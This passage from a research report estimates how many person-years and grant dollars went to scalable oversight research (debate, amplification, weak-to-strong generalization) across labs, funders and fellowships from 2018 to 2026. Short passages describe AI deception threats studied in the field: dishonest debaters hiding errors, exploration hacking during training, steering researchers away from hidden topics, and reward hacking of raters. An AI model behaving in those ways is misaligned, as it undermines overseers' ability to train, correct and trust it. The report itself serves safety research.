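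The rest of the work is on debate. The main theoretical difficulty has been obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard ones and hide a mistake in one of them, and an honest opponent may know that the argument is wrong but have no practical way to find the mistake. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published in 2025, the opponent gives a probability for each of the smaller claims instead of finding the mistake, and the first debater has to say which probability is unreasonable. A dishonest debater can't do this, because the obfuscation that confused the opponent confuses it too.

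The early experiments went less well. By 2024 the team had tested existing language models as debaters and judges, without training them for either role. When the debaters had information that the judge lacked, debate did significantly worse than giving the judge the information. When the debaters had no such advantage, weak judges did no better with a debate than without one. Shah and colleagues thought the debaters' arguments seemed good and blamed the judges more, but they planned to train both.

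In early 2025 Google DeepMind hoped to show by the end of the year that some form of debate could beat strong alternatives on a realistic task. This was one of six goals, of which it expected to meet four or five. In July 2026 Shah and Farquhar wrote that empirical work on debate took up most of the oversight team's effort but was still unpublished. A count of papers would therefore miss most of what may be the largest debate project in the world.

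If half (low estimate) to three quarters (high estimate) of the team's oversight work met the narrow definition, the team has had two to nine FTEs a year on such work since 2024. That gives 6–27 person-years for 2024 to 2026, and 10–43 for DeepMind since 2018.

### Superalignment and what became of its staff

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. *Introducing Superalignment* named Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, as the team's leaders, and said that members of an earlier team would join them. Most of Aschenbrenner's seven people were probably among those members, so adding all seven to Superalignment's staff would probably count most of them twice.

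Leike said that month on the AXRP podcast (*Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023) that the team had about 20 people, might have 30 by the end of the year, and was unlikely ever to have more than 100. He expected further growth to come from AI systems doing alignment research, the equivalent of "millions of virtual people". OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after ten months. At 20 to 30 people, that amounts to between 17 and 25 person-years.

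Only some of that work met the narrow definition. 80,000 Hours, which also interviewed Leike that summer, listed three ways he expected AI to help solve alignment: interpretability, generalization and scalable oversight. Both definitions exclude interpretability. The work on generalization led to the paper on weak-to-strong generalization. Leike, like Burns and colleagues, treated generalization as separate from scalable oversight.

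He wanted to use generalization methods and scalable oversight to test each other. His team could train one model with each approach, then have the two models check each other's answers. In an early version of the experiment, the researchers called a problem easy if a small model solved it and hard if it didn't, then looked for ways to make a large model more accurate on both kinds.

Counting weak-to-strong generalization as narrow scalable oversight greatly increases Superalignment's total. The weak-to-strong paper has 12 authors, including Leike and Sutskever, who were running the whole team. The other ten would be 40% of a team of 25. They also had other projects, while a few colleagues who weren't on the paper worked on debate and related schemes. The team plausibly spent a quarter to a half of its time on narrow work, or 4–13 person-years. Without weak-to-strong generalization, the figure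 would be perhaps a third of that.

The team broke up quickly. Aschenbrenner left OpenAI in April 2024. Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other research groups. Sutskever co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence. Leike went to Anthropic, as did Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who were among the main contributors to the weak-to-strong paper. Bowen Baker and Leo Gao, who also worked on that paper, were still at OpenAI in 2025, when they helped write a paper on catching misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning.

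OpenAI lost its oversight team, but several of the team's members stayed in the field. All five of the people just named who went to Anthropic or stayed at OpenAI continued in safety research, although Baker and Gao had moved on to a subject that neither definition clearly covers. This suggests that experience with oversight carries over to neighbouring problems, which matters for the opportunity cost. However, five people out of 20 or 30 is a small sample, and the best-known researchers are the easiest to track and the most likely to find another safety job.

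### Anthropic

Anthropic may have done more of this research than any other company, but its staffing is the hardest to estimate. Bowman and colleagues ran their 2022 experiment there, Anthropic researchers worked on debate in 2023, and the company had a Scalable Alignment team after Leike arrived in 2024. However, its staff also developed Constitutional AI and built one of the largest interpretability groups, and most of its safety papers are not about the four methods.

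The best available figures are McAleese's, at 15 technical safety FTEs in 2022 and 40 in 2025. Assuming steady growth between those years and no change in 2026 gives:

15 + 23 + 32 + 40 + 40 = 150 person-years of safety research

If 5% to 20% of that went to the four methods, Anthropic contributed 8–30 person-years. At 5%, that would be less than one person in 2022 and two in 2025. At 20%, it would be three people in 2022 and eight in 2025, about the size of a dedicated team with occasional help from colleagues.

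Both ends could be too low, because McAleese's totals may be. In a footnote to Google DeepMind's 2025 notice, a DeepMind employee guesses that Anthropic's safety team was "substantially larger" than DeepMind's, which DeepMind says had at least 30 people in the middle of 2024. Forty is hardly "substantially larger" than 30, and it is smaller than 50. The employee also estimates that the two companies published similar numbers of safety papers in 2023 and 2024, and tentatively concludes that Anthropic's team was less productive. Anthropic may instead have kept more of its work private, and the employee acknowledges that assessing productivity properly would require knowing how much non-public work each company does.

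### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI's alignment team is the youngest of the eight and the only one inside a government. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau described it as a new team that writes safety cases and funds other people's alignment research. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The team starts with the claim that the system is safe, works out what else would have to be true for that claim to hold, and turns each requirement into a research problem.

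Pfau's main example uses debate as the training method. The argument then holds only if honest answers win when both debaters play as well as they can, and if training brings the model to that level of play. Training could fall short if the model deliberately avoided trying behaviour that would be reinforced, which researchers call exploration hacking. Another problem arises after training, when people consult the model many times. Each answer might look reasonable while the series as a whole steers them away from a line of research the model would prefer to hide.

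Only the first of these requirements is strictly about debate. Pfau suggests checking that training has worked by borrowing from learning theory, searching for inputs that make a model behave badly, and building models with known faults. He says the same problems would come up if another oversight method replaced debate. Much of the team's work is therefore about oversight in general and would be useful even if debate failed.

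AISI has not published the team's size. Its paper on the debate safety case has four authors, including Irving, whose role as chief scientist covers the whole institute. Assuming 1.5–5 FTEs a year on narrow work in 2025 and 2026, after allowing for the time the team spends choosing and managing grants, the total is 3–10 person-years.

### Who is still working on oversight in 2026

In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) advertised jobs at Google DeepMind in every area their team works on. Google DeepMind said it planned to keep investing in amplified oversight because alignment was the only approach it knew of that might scale to very powerful systems. But it expected a growing share of its effort to go into putting its research into practice, mainly by aligning current models and monitoring AI agents.

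Shah had described the same change seven months earlier in an interview with Rob Wiblin. He said his team already had plenty of ideas and increasingly needed people to get the obvious ones working inside Gemini, Google's main AI model, without breaking something else. Debate is not yet one of those obvious ideas, so its share of the team may shrink even if the number of people working on it stays the same.

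Probably three of the eight teams are still doing scalable oversight work in the narrow sense. In 2025, Leike was leading a team at Anthropic and AISI researchers were publishing on debate. That is the last firm evidence for either team, so counting them as active through 2026 is an assumption, though a fairly safe one. OpenAI has not named a successor to Superalignment, and its later work on monitoring a model's reasoning is a different subject. Ought's staff now make Elicit. ARC continued with its mathematical approach. NYU's series of debate papers ended in 2024, and Bowman was at Anthropic by then.

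Together those three had roughly six to 22 FTEs on the four methods in 2025. Multiplying McAleese's total for the field by the narrow methods' share of the links in Arb Research's survey gave six, which is about the low end of that range. That estimate is probably too low, since DeepMind has not yet published its more recent debate experiments.

### Person-years by team

The eight teams' work adds up to 50–157 person-years since 2018, counting 2026 as a full year. If the errors in the rows were independent, the range would be about 80–127. The right range is probably somewhere between the two, as with McAleese's 2022 count.

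The total also leaves out OpenAI after May 2024, universities other than NYU, and independent researchers, so the true figure is probably above the middle of the range. DeepMind's row is the most uncertain. Its high estimate exceeds its low one by 33 person-years, nearly a third of the gap between the two totals. A single published headcount for DeepMind's oversight team would improve the estimate more than better data on Ought, ARC, NYU and AISI combined.

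| Team | Years counted | Basis for the estimate | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety and alignment teams | 2018 to mid-2023 | Authorship to 2020; Aschenbrenner's count of about seven in 2023 | 11 | 25 |
| Ought | 2018–2022 | Authorship, with a reduced share after the move to Elicit | 11 | 26 |
| DeepMind | 2018–2026 | Authorship to 2023; team size of 30–50 in 2024 and an assumed share | 10 | 43 |
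| Alignment Research Center | 2021–2026 | Subject of its research | 0 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 2022–2026 | McAleese's staff counts and an assumed share of 5–20% | 8 | 30 |
| NYU Alignment Research Group | 2022–2024 | Repeated authorship | 3 | 8 |
| OpenAI Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Leike's figures of 20–30 and an assumed share of a quarter to a half | 4 | 13 |
| UK AI Security Institute alignment team | 2025–2026 | Authorship, less time spent on grants | 3 | 10 |
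| **Total** | **2018–2026** | | **50** | **157** |

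## Grants and calls for proposals

OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic account for about two thirds of those person-years, and they pay their own staff. Grants fund much of the rest. Grants are better documented than company salaries because many funders publish the recipient, the amount and a sentence or two about the purpose. However, readers can rarely tell from these descriptions whether the money will go to debate, interpretability or overheads such as rent.

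### Searching a grant database

The most important records are those of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It gives away money for the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and many of its grants are unrelated to AI. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*, a copy of one grant record, is listed with more than 2,600 others from the same funder, including grants for air quality, housing advocacy and short-form video.

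An estimate of a funder's spending on oversight starts with the grants it files under AI risk. Searching their titles and descriptions for "oversight", "debate", "amplification", "weak-to-strong" and other names for the methods picks out candidates, and reading each one shows whether it meets the narrow definition, only the broad one, or neither. The remaining grants also need to be read, since many of them support a whole organisation and mention no method.

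Counting grants without reading their descriptions leads to including some wrongly and missing others. Manifund, a site for small grants, lists $10,000 for a project called "Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI". A search for "scalable" and "oversight" would find it, although it sounds more like public control of AI than better supervision of a model in training.

Missed grants are probably the bigger problem. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University AI Alignment Research (Barrett and Viteri)* records $153,820 for "research on AI alignment" by a professor and a student, with no further detail. Longterm Wiki's *University of Utah — AI Alignment Research* is a little more specific. It lists $140,000 for Daniel Brown to study ways of verifying how far an AI system is aligned with human values. This research is not on one of the four methods, and it counts as theory of oversight only if it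 turns out to be about what a supervisor can establish. The papers a grant leads to are a better guide than its description, but they may take years to appear.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a useful example because its research is close to the boundary of scalable oversight. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,250,000 over two years for ARC's general support. Longterm Wiki's description of the grant mentions techniques that could "effectively scale up to future systems" but not debate, amplification or oversight, so the keyword search would miss the grant. The description also refers to earlier support from March 2022, which anyone adding up ARC's funding would have to find separately.

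The next step is to spread the award over its term:

oversight spending in a year = award × (months of the term in that year ÷ months in the whole term) × oversight share

We assume the term began on 1 November 2022 and that ARC spent the money evenly over it. Only the broad definition includes ARC's work on the theory of oversight. The general support could have paid for that work or for ARC's team that tested models for dangerous capabilities, which later became a separate organisation, METR. A fair guess is that a quarter to a half of the money counts under the broad definition.

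| Year | Months | Total spending | Broad oversight spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 | $104,000 | $26,000–52,000 |
| 2023 | 12 | $625,000 | $156,000–313,000 |
| 2024 | 10 | $521,000 | $130,000–260,000 |
| **Whole term** | **24** | **$1,250,000** | **$313,000–625,000** |

Putting the whole award in 2022 would overstate that year's spending twelvefold. Spreading it evenly is still only an approximation, because funders pay at different times. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*, its Challenge Fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on their milestones. A foundation that pays in advance may transfer the money long before the grantee spends it.

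### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

Grants for general support are hard to classify by research topic, but a request for proposals lists the research the funder wants. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months, and substantially more if it received enough good applications. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for anything from access to commercial models to a new research institute.

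The call listed 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy said it was especially eager to fund eight of them and would set a high bar for three. It cautioned that the list reflected what its evaluators knew well and was not a ranking of the most important problems.

None of the 21 areas in Open Philanthropy's call was scalable oversight. One starred area was control evaluations, which test whether safeguards still work when AI systems try to get round them. Open Philanthropy wanted more of these tests, "especially on scalable oversight protocols like AI debate". An unstarred area covered reward hacking of human oversight, in which models trick their raters into giving them scores they don't deserve. The call asked for experiments on when this happens and how serious it is, not for better ways to supervise, so this area fits even the broad definition only loosely.

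If Open Philanthropy had divided the $40 million equally, each area would have received $1.9 million. But it preferred some areas, so a better guess might give each starred area two shares, each unmarked area one and each daggered area half a share. That makes 27.5 shares of about $1.45 million each, or $2.9 million for control evaluations and $1.5 million for reward hacking. If all the control evaluation money counts as debate research, the upper limit is $2.9 million under the narrow definition. The broad definition adds reward hacking, which raises the limit to $4.4 million. The lower limit is zero under both definitions, because applicants could have proposed control evaluations unrelated to debate.

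These figures are fractions of what Open Philanthropy planned to spend. The total it awarded and how that money was split could both be quite different.

Open Philanthropy funded around $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to an analysis in Transformer's July 2025 news report *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.) Oversight alone must have received less, since the total includes other alignment research.

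### What Rohin Shah thought was missing

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind welcomed the 2025 call in an online comment but was sad that it put so little emphasis on alignment, by which he meant building systems that do what their developers intend. He thought only one area, on alternatives to adversarial training, was clearly relevant to alignment. Three kinds of work excited him more than the median area in the call. The first was amplified oversight, provided researchers train the systems, as the original debate paper proposed. The second was limiting how far ahead a model optimizes, as in his team's work on MONA. The third was building a complete AI system that combines several safety techniques and is useful and safe.

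Shah also objected to how the call included debate. A control evaluation replaces the model with a hostile one and checks whether the safeguards hold while that model is in use. Shah says debate is meant to produce a trustworthy model through training, so replacing that model with a hostile one removes what the method is for. If he is right, the call mentioned debate only for research that doesn't test the method's main claim, and the narrow share of the $40 million is close to zero.

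Shah allowed that researchers could start with a hostile model and test whether training it through debate makes it safe. He would call this an alignment stress test, which was another of the starred areas. An applicant could therefore have proposed research on debate, but would have had to present it as a stress test.

In his comment, he also said he thought people should give up the term "scalable oversight" because they use it in so many conflicting ways. He mostly talks about "recursive techniques for reward generation" instead, so searching grant records for the usual keywords would not find a grant described in those words.

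Shah could see why a funder might leave this research to companies. It needs models close to the frontier, the infrastructure to run reinforcement learning on them and a lot of computing power, and it produces fewer papers for the money. He still thought academics should attempt it, because universities and non-profits together are much larger than the leading companies.

Another researcher doubted that outside work on debate would change much. He argued that if debate improved the feedback models get in training, people trying to make models more useful would notice and adopt it anyway. Otherwise, he said, companies would ignore it because the case that it reduces risk is weak.

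Shah replied that debate involves many fiddly design decisions and expensive training with several agents, so he would weakly bet against other researchers working it out on their own. He admitted that debate did not work yet, but thought it more likely than not that it would produce decent results in at least one language-model task by the end of 2025. The other researcher later wrote that he had been at least somewhat wrong, and agreed that the call had left out some exciting work on debate.

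They disagree about whether a grant would change what companies do. An evaluator who agreed with the sceptic could leave debate off the list without thinking it was a bad idea.

### OpenAI's fast grants and the AI Safety Fund

In December 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million of Superalignment Fast Grants, backed by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. It named weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability and scalable oversight as topics, but allowed others. Two of the three count as oversight in this report, so this was probably the large programme most focused on oversight. Part of the money was for graduate students' stipends and computing.

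OpenAI does not appear to have published a breakdown of the awards by topic. A reasonable range for oversight under the broad definition is $3.3 million to $6.7 million. The upper figure applies if the three named topics shared all the money equally, and the lower figure applies if half the money went to topics that OpenAI had not named. The total under the narrow definition could be as low as $1.7 million if the grants for scalable oversight went mainly to critique models and other work that only the broad definition includes.

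The AI Safety Fund's grantees, by contrast, have project titles. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the fund in late 2023 with several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn. It has just over $10 million. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists a second group of 11 grantees, who were chosen from over 100 proposals and share more than $5 million. The Forum has run the fund since the original manager, the Meridian Institute, announced its closure in June 2025.

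The calls behind these 11 grants covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content, so most of the titles are about dangerous capabilities, such as automated red-teaming for biosecurity risks. Apollo Research received a grant for monitors to detect scheming by AI agents, which is supervision in the everyday sense but does not use any of the listed methods. The Institute for Decentralized AI is working on "Scalable, Decentralized Oversight for Multi-Agent Networks". The title has both keywords, but the project seems to be about how networks of agents can keep each other in check.

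None of the 11 titles meets the narrow definition, and at most one meets the broad one. The average grant was about $455,000, so oversight's share of the second round is between zero and half a million dollars. The companies that developed the four methods paid into this fund, but its calls for proposals were for research on other topics.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. In February 2026 it added £12 million and announced its first awards. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so roughly one application in 13 succeeded.

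The original partners included two other British public bodies (UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency), the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the Canadian research organisation CIFAR. They also included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund. The second wave added OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy.

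OpenAI's £5.6 million is the only individual contribution AISI specified in its February announcement. It is nearly half of the £12 million that AISI added and about a fifth of the £27 million total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives the same contribution as $7.5 million, so anyone using both announcements could easily count it twice. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes OpenAI as saying that its money does not influence which projects AISI selects. At the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's two figures, £27 million is about $36 million, but Business Today puts it at $34 million.

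The first round of grants appears to have used up the £27 million, at an average of about £450,000 a project, although this is not entirely clear. In August 2026 the fund's website, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, listed over £27 million as awarded to more than 60 projects in the first round. It also described a similar programme as unlikely in 2026, although AISI expected to offer other academic grants. But the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a press release from 20 February, had described the money as available and promised a second round that summer, which suggested that AISI had kept some back.

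Classifying the 60 projects properly would require reading a summary of each one and weighting it by the size of its grant. The weighting matters because awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, so three projects on debate could cost anywhere from £150,000 to £3 million, or from under 1% to 11% of the fund.

AISI publishes a full list of the awardees but described only three projects in its announcement:

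| Project | What the grant pays for | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI (LawZero) | A system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language people can read | No | Arguably |
| Mechanism and information design (Yale, MIT and others) | Economic theory of the incentives and memory of deployed AI systems | No | Probably not |
| Precision optimisation (Stanford) | A training method whose results are easier to predict | No | No |

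Scientist AI comes closest because one component checks what the other proposes, as a critique model does. But AISI's description doesn't include opposing debaters or a weaker judge to decide between them.

Three projects are too few to say much about the other 57. If one project in five were about debate, a random sample of three would include none of them about half the time. AISI chose these three to illustrate the range of the portfolio, so they are not a random sample either.

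Applicants to the fund could address either AI control, which means preventing AI systems from taking harmful actions even if they attempt them, or alignment, which means building systems that don't attempt them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that it had deliberately focused on areas it thought the safety community underrated. In *Our priority research areas*, it sorts its questions by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and welcomes other ideas.

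Several of those disciplines suit oversight research. Business Today mentions economics, game theory, cognitive science, cryptography and computational complexity. The theory of debate comes from computational complexity, and cognitive scientists study how well people judge arguments. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists Shafi Goldwasser as an adviser, and she helped invent interactive proofs, the field of mathematics that debate draws on most. Irving is also AISI's chief scientist, so it would be surprising if none of the 60 projects were about debate.

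Most of the projects are probably not about scalable oversight, given how many fields they cover. A reasonable assumption is that 5% to 20% of the money, or three to 12 projects of average size, fits the narrow definition, and 15% to 40% fits the broad one. That comes to $1.8–7.2 million under the narrow definition and $5.4–14.4 million under the broad one.

Forty-one shortlisted proposals were not funded. Funding them all at the average award would have cost about £18 million. Reviewers presumably rejected some of them for serious faults, so they were not all as good as the funded ones.

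AISI's smaller programmes add little funding for scalable oversight. The Challenge Fund gives £50,000 to £200,000 a project, mostly for problems such as cyber-attacks and the misuse of AI. The Systemic Safety Grants support 20 projects on how society can withstand AI failures in places such as hospitals and energy grids.

### Grants to whole organisations

In July 2026 Resolution, a non-profit that had started the month before, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, more than all of these programmes combined. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reported that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". The grant is four times what Open Philanthropy had planned to spend on its 2025 call.

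Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the group needs. The grant is meant to speed up alignment theory and rigorous experiments, partly by having AI systems do some of the reasoning. Resolution will pass on a small part of the base as grants to others, so counting those grants again at the receiving end would overstate total funding.

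Resolution's announcement does not divide the budget by research area or mention debate or oversight. A group that wants mathematical grounds for trusting AI systems might well work on the theory of oversight, which would count under the broad definition, but it might equally spend most of its time on learning theory or the structure of neural networks. A generous upper limit is half the money for the broad share and a tenth for the narrow share, and either could be zero.

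Redwood Research is easier to classify. It runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). The group is best known for its work on AI control, so almost none of this grant belongs under either definition. Its founder and chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, helped to write the 2018 amplification paper, so an estimate that counted all the later funding of people who wrote oversight papers would wrongly include the whole grant.

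In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the non-profit FAR.AI describes its purpose as making advanced AI safe, robust and aligned with human values, which is broader than scalable oversight. Up to a tenth of the money might go to oversight. FAR.AI is also one of the AI Safety Fund's 11 grantees, so the two totals may overlap slightly.

In the oldest example, Tuna and Moskovitz gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017 through their foundation, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. The gift came a year before this report's starting date, but if OpenAI spent the money evenly from 2017 to 2019, $20 million paid for work in 2018 and 2019. Some of that may have helped pay for the research on debate and amplification. The $20 million should not be added to a total that already includes the cost of the OpenAI safety team's time.

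### Funds with many small grants

The Long-Term Future Fund collects donations and gives mostly small grants, many of them to individuals, including stipends for people trying to enter the field. The grants are small enough that one person's change of topic can change how a whole grant should be classified. The share that went to oversight can be estimated reliably only by reading each grant. Open Philanthropy, a larger funder, has given to the fund, so some of the money also appears in its records.

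The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from Tallinn, allocates grants in a way that makes its spending on oversight hard to estimate. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (thezvi, 2026) describes the method, called the "S-Process". Each participant draws a curve for every organisation, showing how much good they think each further dollar would do there. The participants then take turns giving money to whichever organisation is highest on their own curves at that point. Nobody has to choose between research areas such as debate and interpretability, so the share going to oversight has to be estimated from what each organisation does, as with ARC.

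Lightcone Commons, a new platform that opens the same process to other donors, expects to distribute about $20 million in its first round. Recommendations are due around 23 October 2026. Evaluators take 2% of the money and the platform takes 3%, so recipients will get about $19 million if the fees come out of the $20 million.

Schmidt Sciences has its own call for safety proposals, SAFE-AI, and also contributes to the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project. The totals already given for those two include its contributions, so adding Schmidt's full safety budget would count that money twice.

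### Oversight's share of safety grants

Seven of the commitments already described come to about $317 million, including some government and company money:

| Commitment | Total, $ million | Narrow, $ million | Broad, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants, 2023 | 10 | 1.7–6.7 | 3.3–6.7 |
| Open Philanthropy's call, 2025 (planned) | 40 | 0–2.9 | 0–4.4 |
| AI Safety Fund, second group | 5 | 0 | 0–0.5 |
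| Alignment Project, 2025–2026 | 36 | 1.8–7.2 | 5.4–14.4 |
| FAR.AI | 30 | 0–3 | 0–3 |
| Redwood Research | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution, 2026 | 160 | 0–16 | 0–80 |
| **Total** | **317** | **3.5–35.8** | **8.7–109** |

On these figures, oversight has received 1–11% of the money under the narrow definition and 3–34% under the broad one. Most of the uncertainty comes from Resolution, which accounts for $80 million of the $100 million difference between the low and high broad totals.

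But Resolution can't have spent much of its grant yet. If its base of $108 million lasts three years from July 2026, it will have spent about $18 million by the end of the year. Counting that instead of the full $160 million reduces the total for the seven commitments to $175 million, and oversight's share becomes 2–12% under the narrow definition and 5–22% under the broad one. These ranges are better for the period to December 2026, though they still count the other six commitments as fully spent.

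The low ends are close to oversight's shares of the papers and posts in Arb Research's 2025 survey, which were about 1% and 3%. The true share of grants may well be near the low end too. The top of the range is right only if every upper limit is right, and several of them are generous.

The $317 million leaves out the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt's own call, the first group of AI Safety Fund grantees and Open Philanthropy's many other grants, including ARC's, so total safety philanthropy since 2018 is almost certainly higher. Including these grants would probably lower the percentage going to oversight, because the seven commitments already include OpenAI's fast grants and the Alignment Project, the two programmes most likely to favour oversight.

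The total may also soon be out of date. Tuna and Moskovitz gave away more than $600 million across all causes in fiscal 2025, and the Resolution grant alone equals about a quarter of that. Berger expects new AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. Stan calls this a modelled projection that her publication has not independently verified. If 1% of that new money went to AI safety, it would come to about $400 million a year, more than all seven commitments combined.

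The missing record that would narrow the ranges most is Resolution's budget by research area. The next most useful would be the amounts and topics of the awards Open Philanthropy made under its 2025 call, followed by a classification of the Alignment Project's 60 grants by subject and size. A careful reader with the list of awardees and a summary of each project could probably classify those grants in a few days.

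## Fellowships and mentored projects

Some people have worked on oversight for only a few months, as research fellows. A research fellowship pairs a newcomer to AI safety with an experienced mentor and usually pays the newcomer a stipend. Most fellows leave before anyone counts an organisation's staff, so they need a separate estimate.

### Size, length and pay

MATS (Machine Learning Alignment & Theory Scholars) is the best documented of these programmes. It had 60 scholars and 15 mentors in summer 2023. According to MATS (2025), the summer 2025 cohort had 98 scholars and 57 mentors, and MATS's *Summer 2026* gives 120 fellows and 100 mentors for the following year. Three other programmes also list scalable oversight as a subject: the Anthropic Fellows Program; Astra, run by Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley; and SPAR (Supervised Program for Alignment Research), which is remote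 and part-time.

| Programme | Participants | Length | Stipend | Compute allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | 63 | 10 weeks | $4,800 a month | Costs reimbursed |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 120 | 10–12 weeks | $15,000 in total | $12,000 in total |
| Anthropic Fellows, pilot | 10–15 | 6 months | – | – |
| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 | – | 4 months | $3,850 a week | About $15,000 a month |
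| Astra, 2026 | – | 5 months | $8,400 a month | About $15,000 a month |
| SPAR, spring 2026 | 137 projects | 3 months, part-time | – | – |

MATS is also raising its stipends and compute budgets. It offered $5,000 a month and $8,000 of compute for autumn 2026, and has advertised $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 of compute for the cohort that starts in January 2027. Much of this money comes from the foundations in the previous section, so adding stipends to grants would count it twice.

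Stipends are also a poor measure of labour. MATS cut its rate from $40 an hour to $30 for winter 2023–24, which let it take about 18 more scholars for the same money. In a survey it ran beforehand, 35% of former scholars said they would have taken part without a stipend.

### Who supervises oversight work

Anthropic's fellowship has the strongest claim of any programme to be training oversight researchers, because its list of 15 potential mentors includes Jan Leike, Samuel Bowman and Collin Burns, who led the papers on recursive reward modelling, measuring oversight and weak-to-strong generalization, respectively. But Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* lists safety as now only one of five workstreams, alongside security, machine learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy.

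Constellation's Astra Fellowship lists scalable oversight as one of four subjects in its empirical stream. Five of the stream's 11 mentors are from Redwood Research, which mainly studies AI control. Another 34 mentors supervise work on strategy and governance. Three of the empirical mentors take part through fellowships that Anthropic and OpenAI run with Constellation, so adding up the fellows in each programme could count some of them twice.

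At MATS, Shi Feng of George Washington University, a former member of NYU's debate group, runs a stream on both oversight and control. Only one of the stream's four listed topics mentions scalable oversight. Many other fellows join a "megastream" that covers oversight, control, model welfare, security and other topics. They choose projects after hearing dozens of pitches in the first week, so nobody can tell from the stream's name how many will work on oversight.

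These figures leave out LASR Labs, a London programme in which small teams write papers under a supervisor, so they are too low if it has supported any oversight work.

### From fellows to person-years

Two short formulas turn a cohort into person-years:

fellows' time = fellows on oversight × weeks ÷ working weeks in a year

mentors' time = fellows on oversight × weeks × mentor hours per fellow per week ÷ working hours in a year

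A year of 46 working weeks at 40 hours gives 1,840 hours. The winter 2023–24 cohort is the best one to try this on, because Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, give most of the numbers. The 63 scholars did research from 8 January to 15 March 2024, which is ten weeks. In a comment on the retrospective, MATS put 17% of their research under "oversight/control". Mentors spent an average of three hours a week communicating with each scholar. (The median was two, but a total needs the average.)

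63 × 17% = 10.7 scholars

10.7 × 10 ÷ 46 = 2.3 person-years of scholars' time

10.7 × 10 × 3 ÷ 1,840 = 0.2 person-years of mentors' time

Eleven scholars in the cohort worked on oversight and control for ten weeks, which amounts to about 2.5 person-years. Their stipends for that period came to about $129,000.

That estimate still misses nearly half the work, because 36 MATS scholars stayed on for an extension from 1 April to 25 July 2024. If 17% of the extension was also about oversight and control, it adds another two person-years. Person-years are also hard to estimate for cohorts whose length is unclear. MATS describes its summer 2023 programme as eight weeks long in one place and three months in another, probably because the longer figure includes preparatory training.

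SPAR asks mentees for five to 20 hours a week over about 13 weeks, so their hours are a better measure of research effort than their number. In spring 2025, it had more than 160 researchers on some 45 projects, or between three and four per project (SPAR, 2025). At that ratio, the two projects that SPAR tagged "scalable oversight" in spring 2026 would have had about seven mentees, who together would have put in between 0.25 and one person-year.

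### Why a fellow's hour counts for less

Counting these hours the same as those of experienced researchers would overstate how much research was done. Of the winter 2023–24 scholars, 48% were still students and only 10% had a PhD. They spent part of their ten weeks on seminars, workshops, discussions of AI strategy and a graded research plan. Their mentors typically shaped the project, and some assigned it. Fellows with ten weeks also spend a larger share of their time learning the tools and the literature than researchers with five years in the field.

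Fellows' time should not be discounted heavily. Mentors thought that 77% of the 56 scholars they evaluated could write a first-author paper for a top conference. The estimate for NYU's debate group, in the section on teams, also includes its PhD students' time in full.

A fellow's hour can reasonably be counted as a third of an experienced researcher's, with a range from a quarter to a half. The scholars' 2.3 person-years then count as 0.8. With mentors' hours still counted in full, the cohort's total falls from 2.5 person-years to about one, with a range of 0.8 to 1.3.

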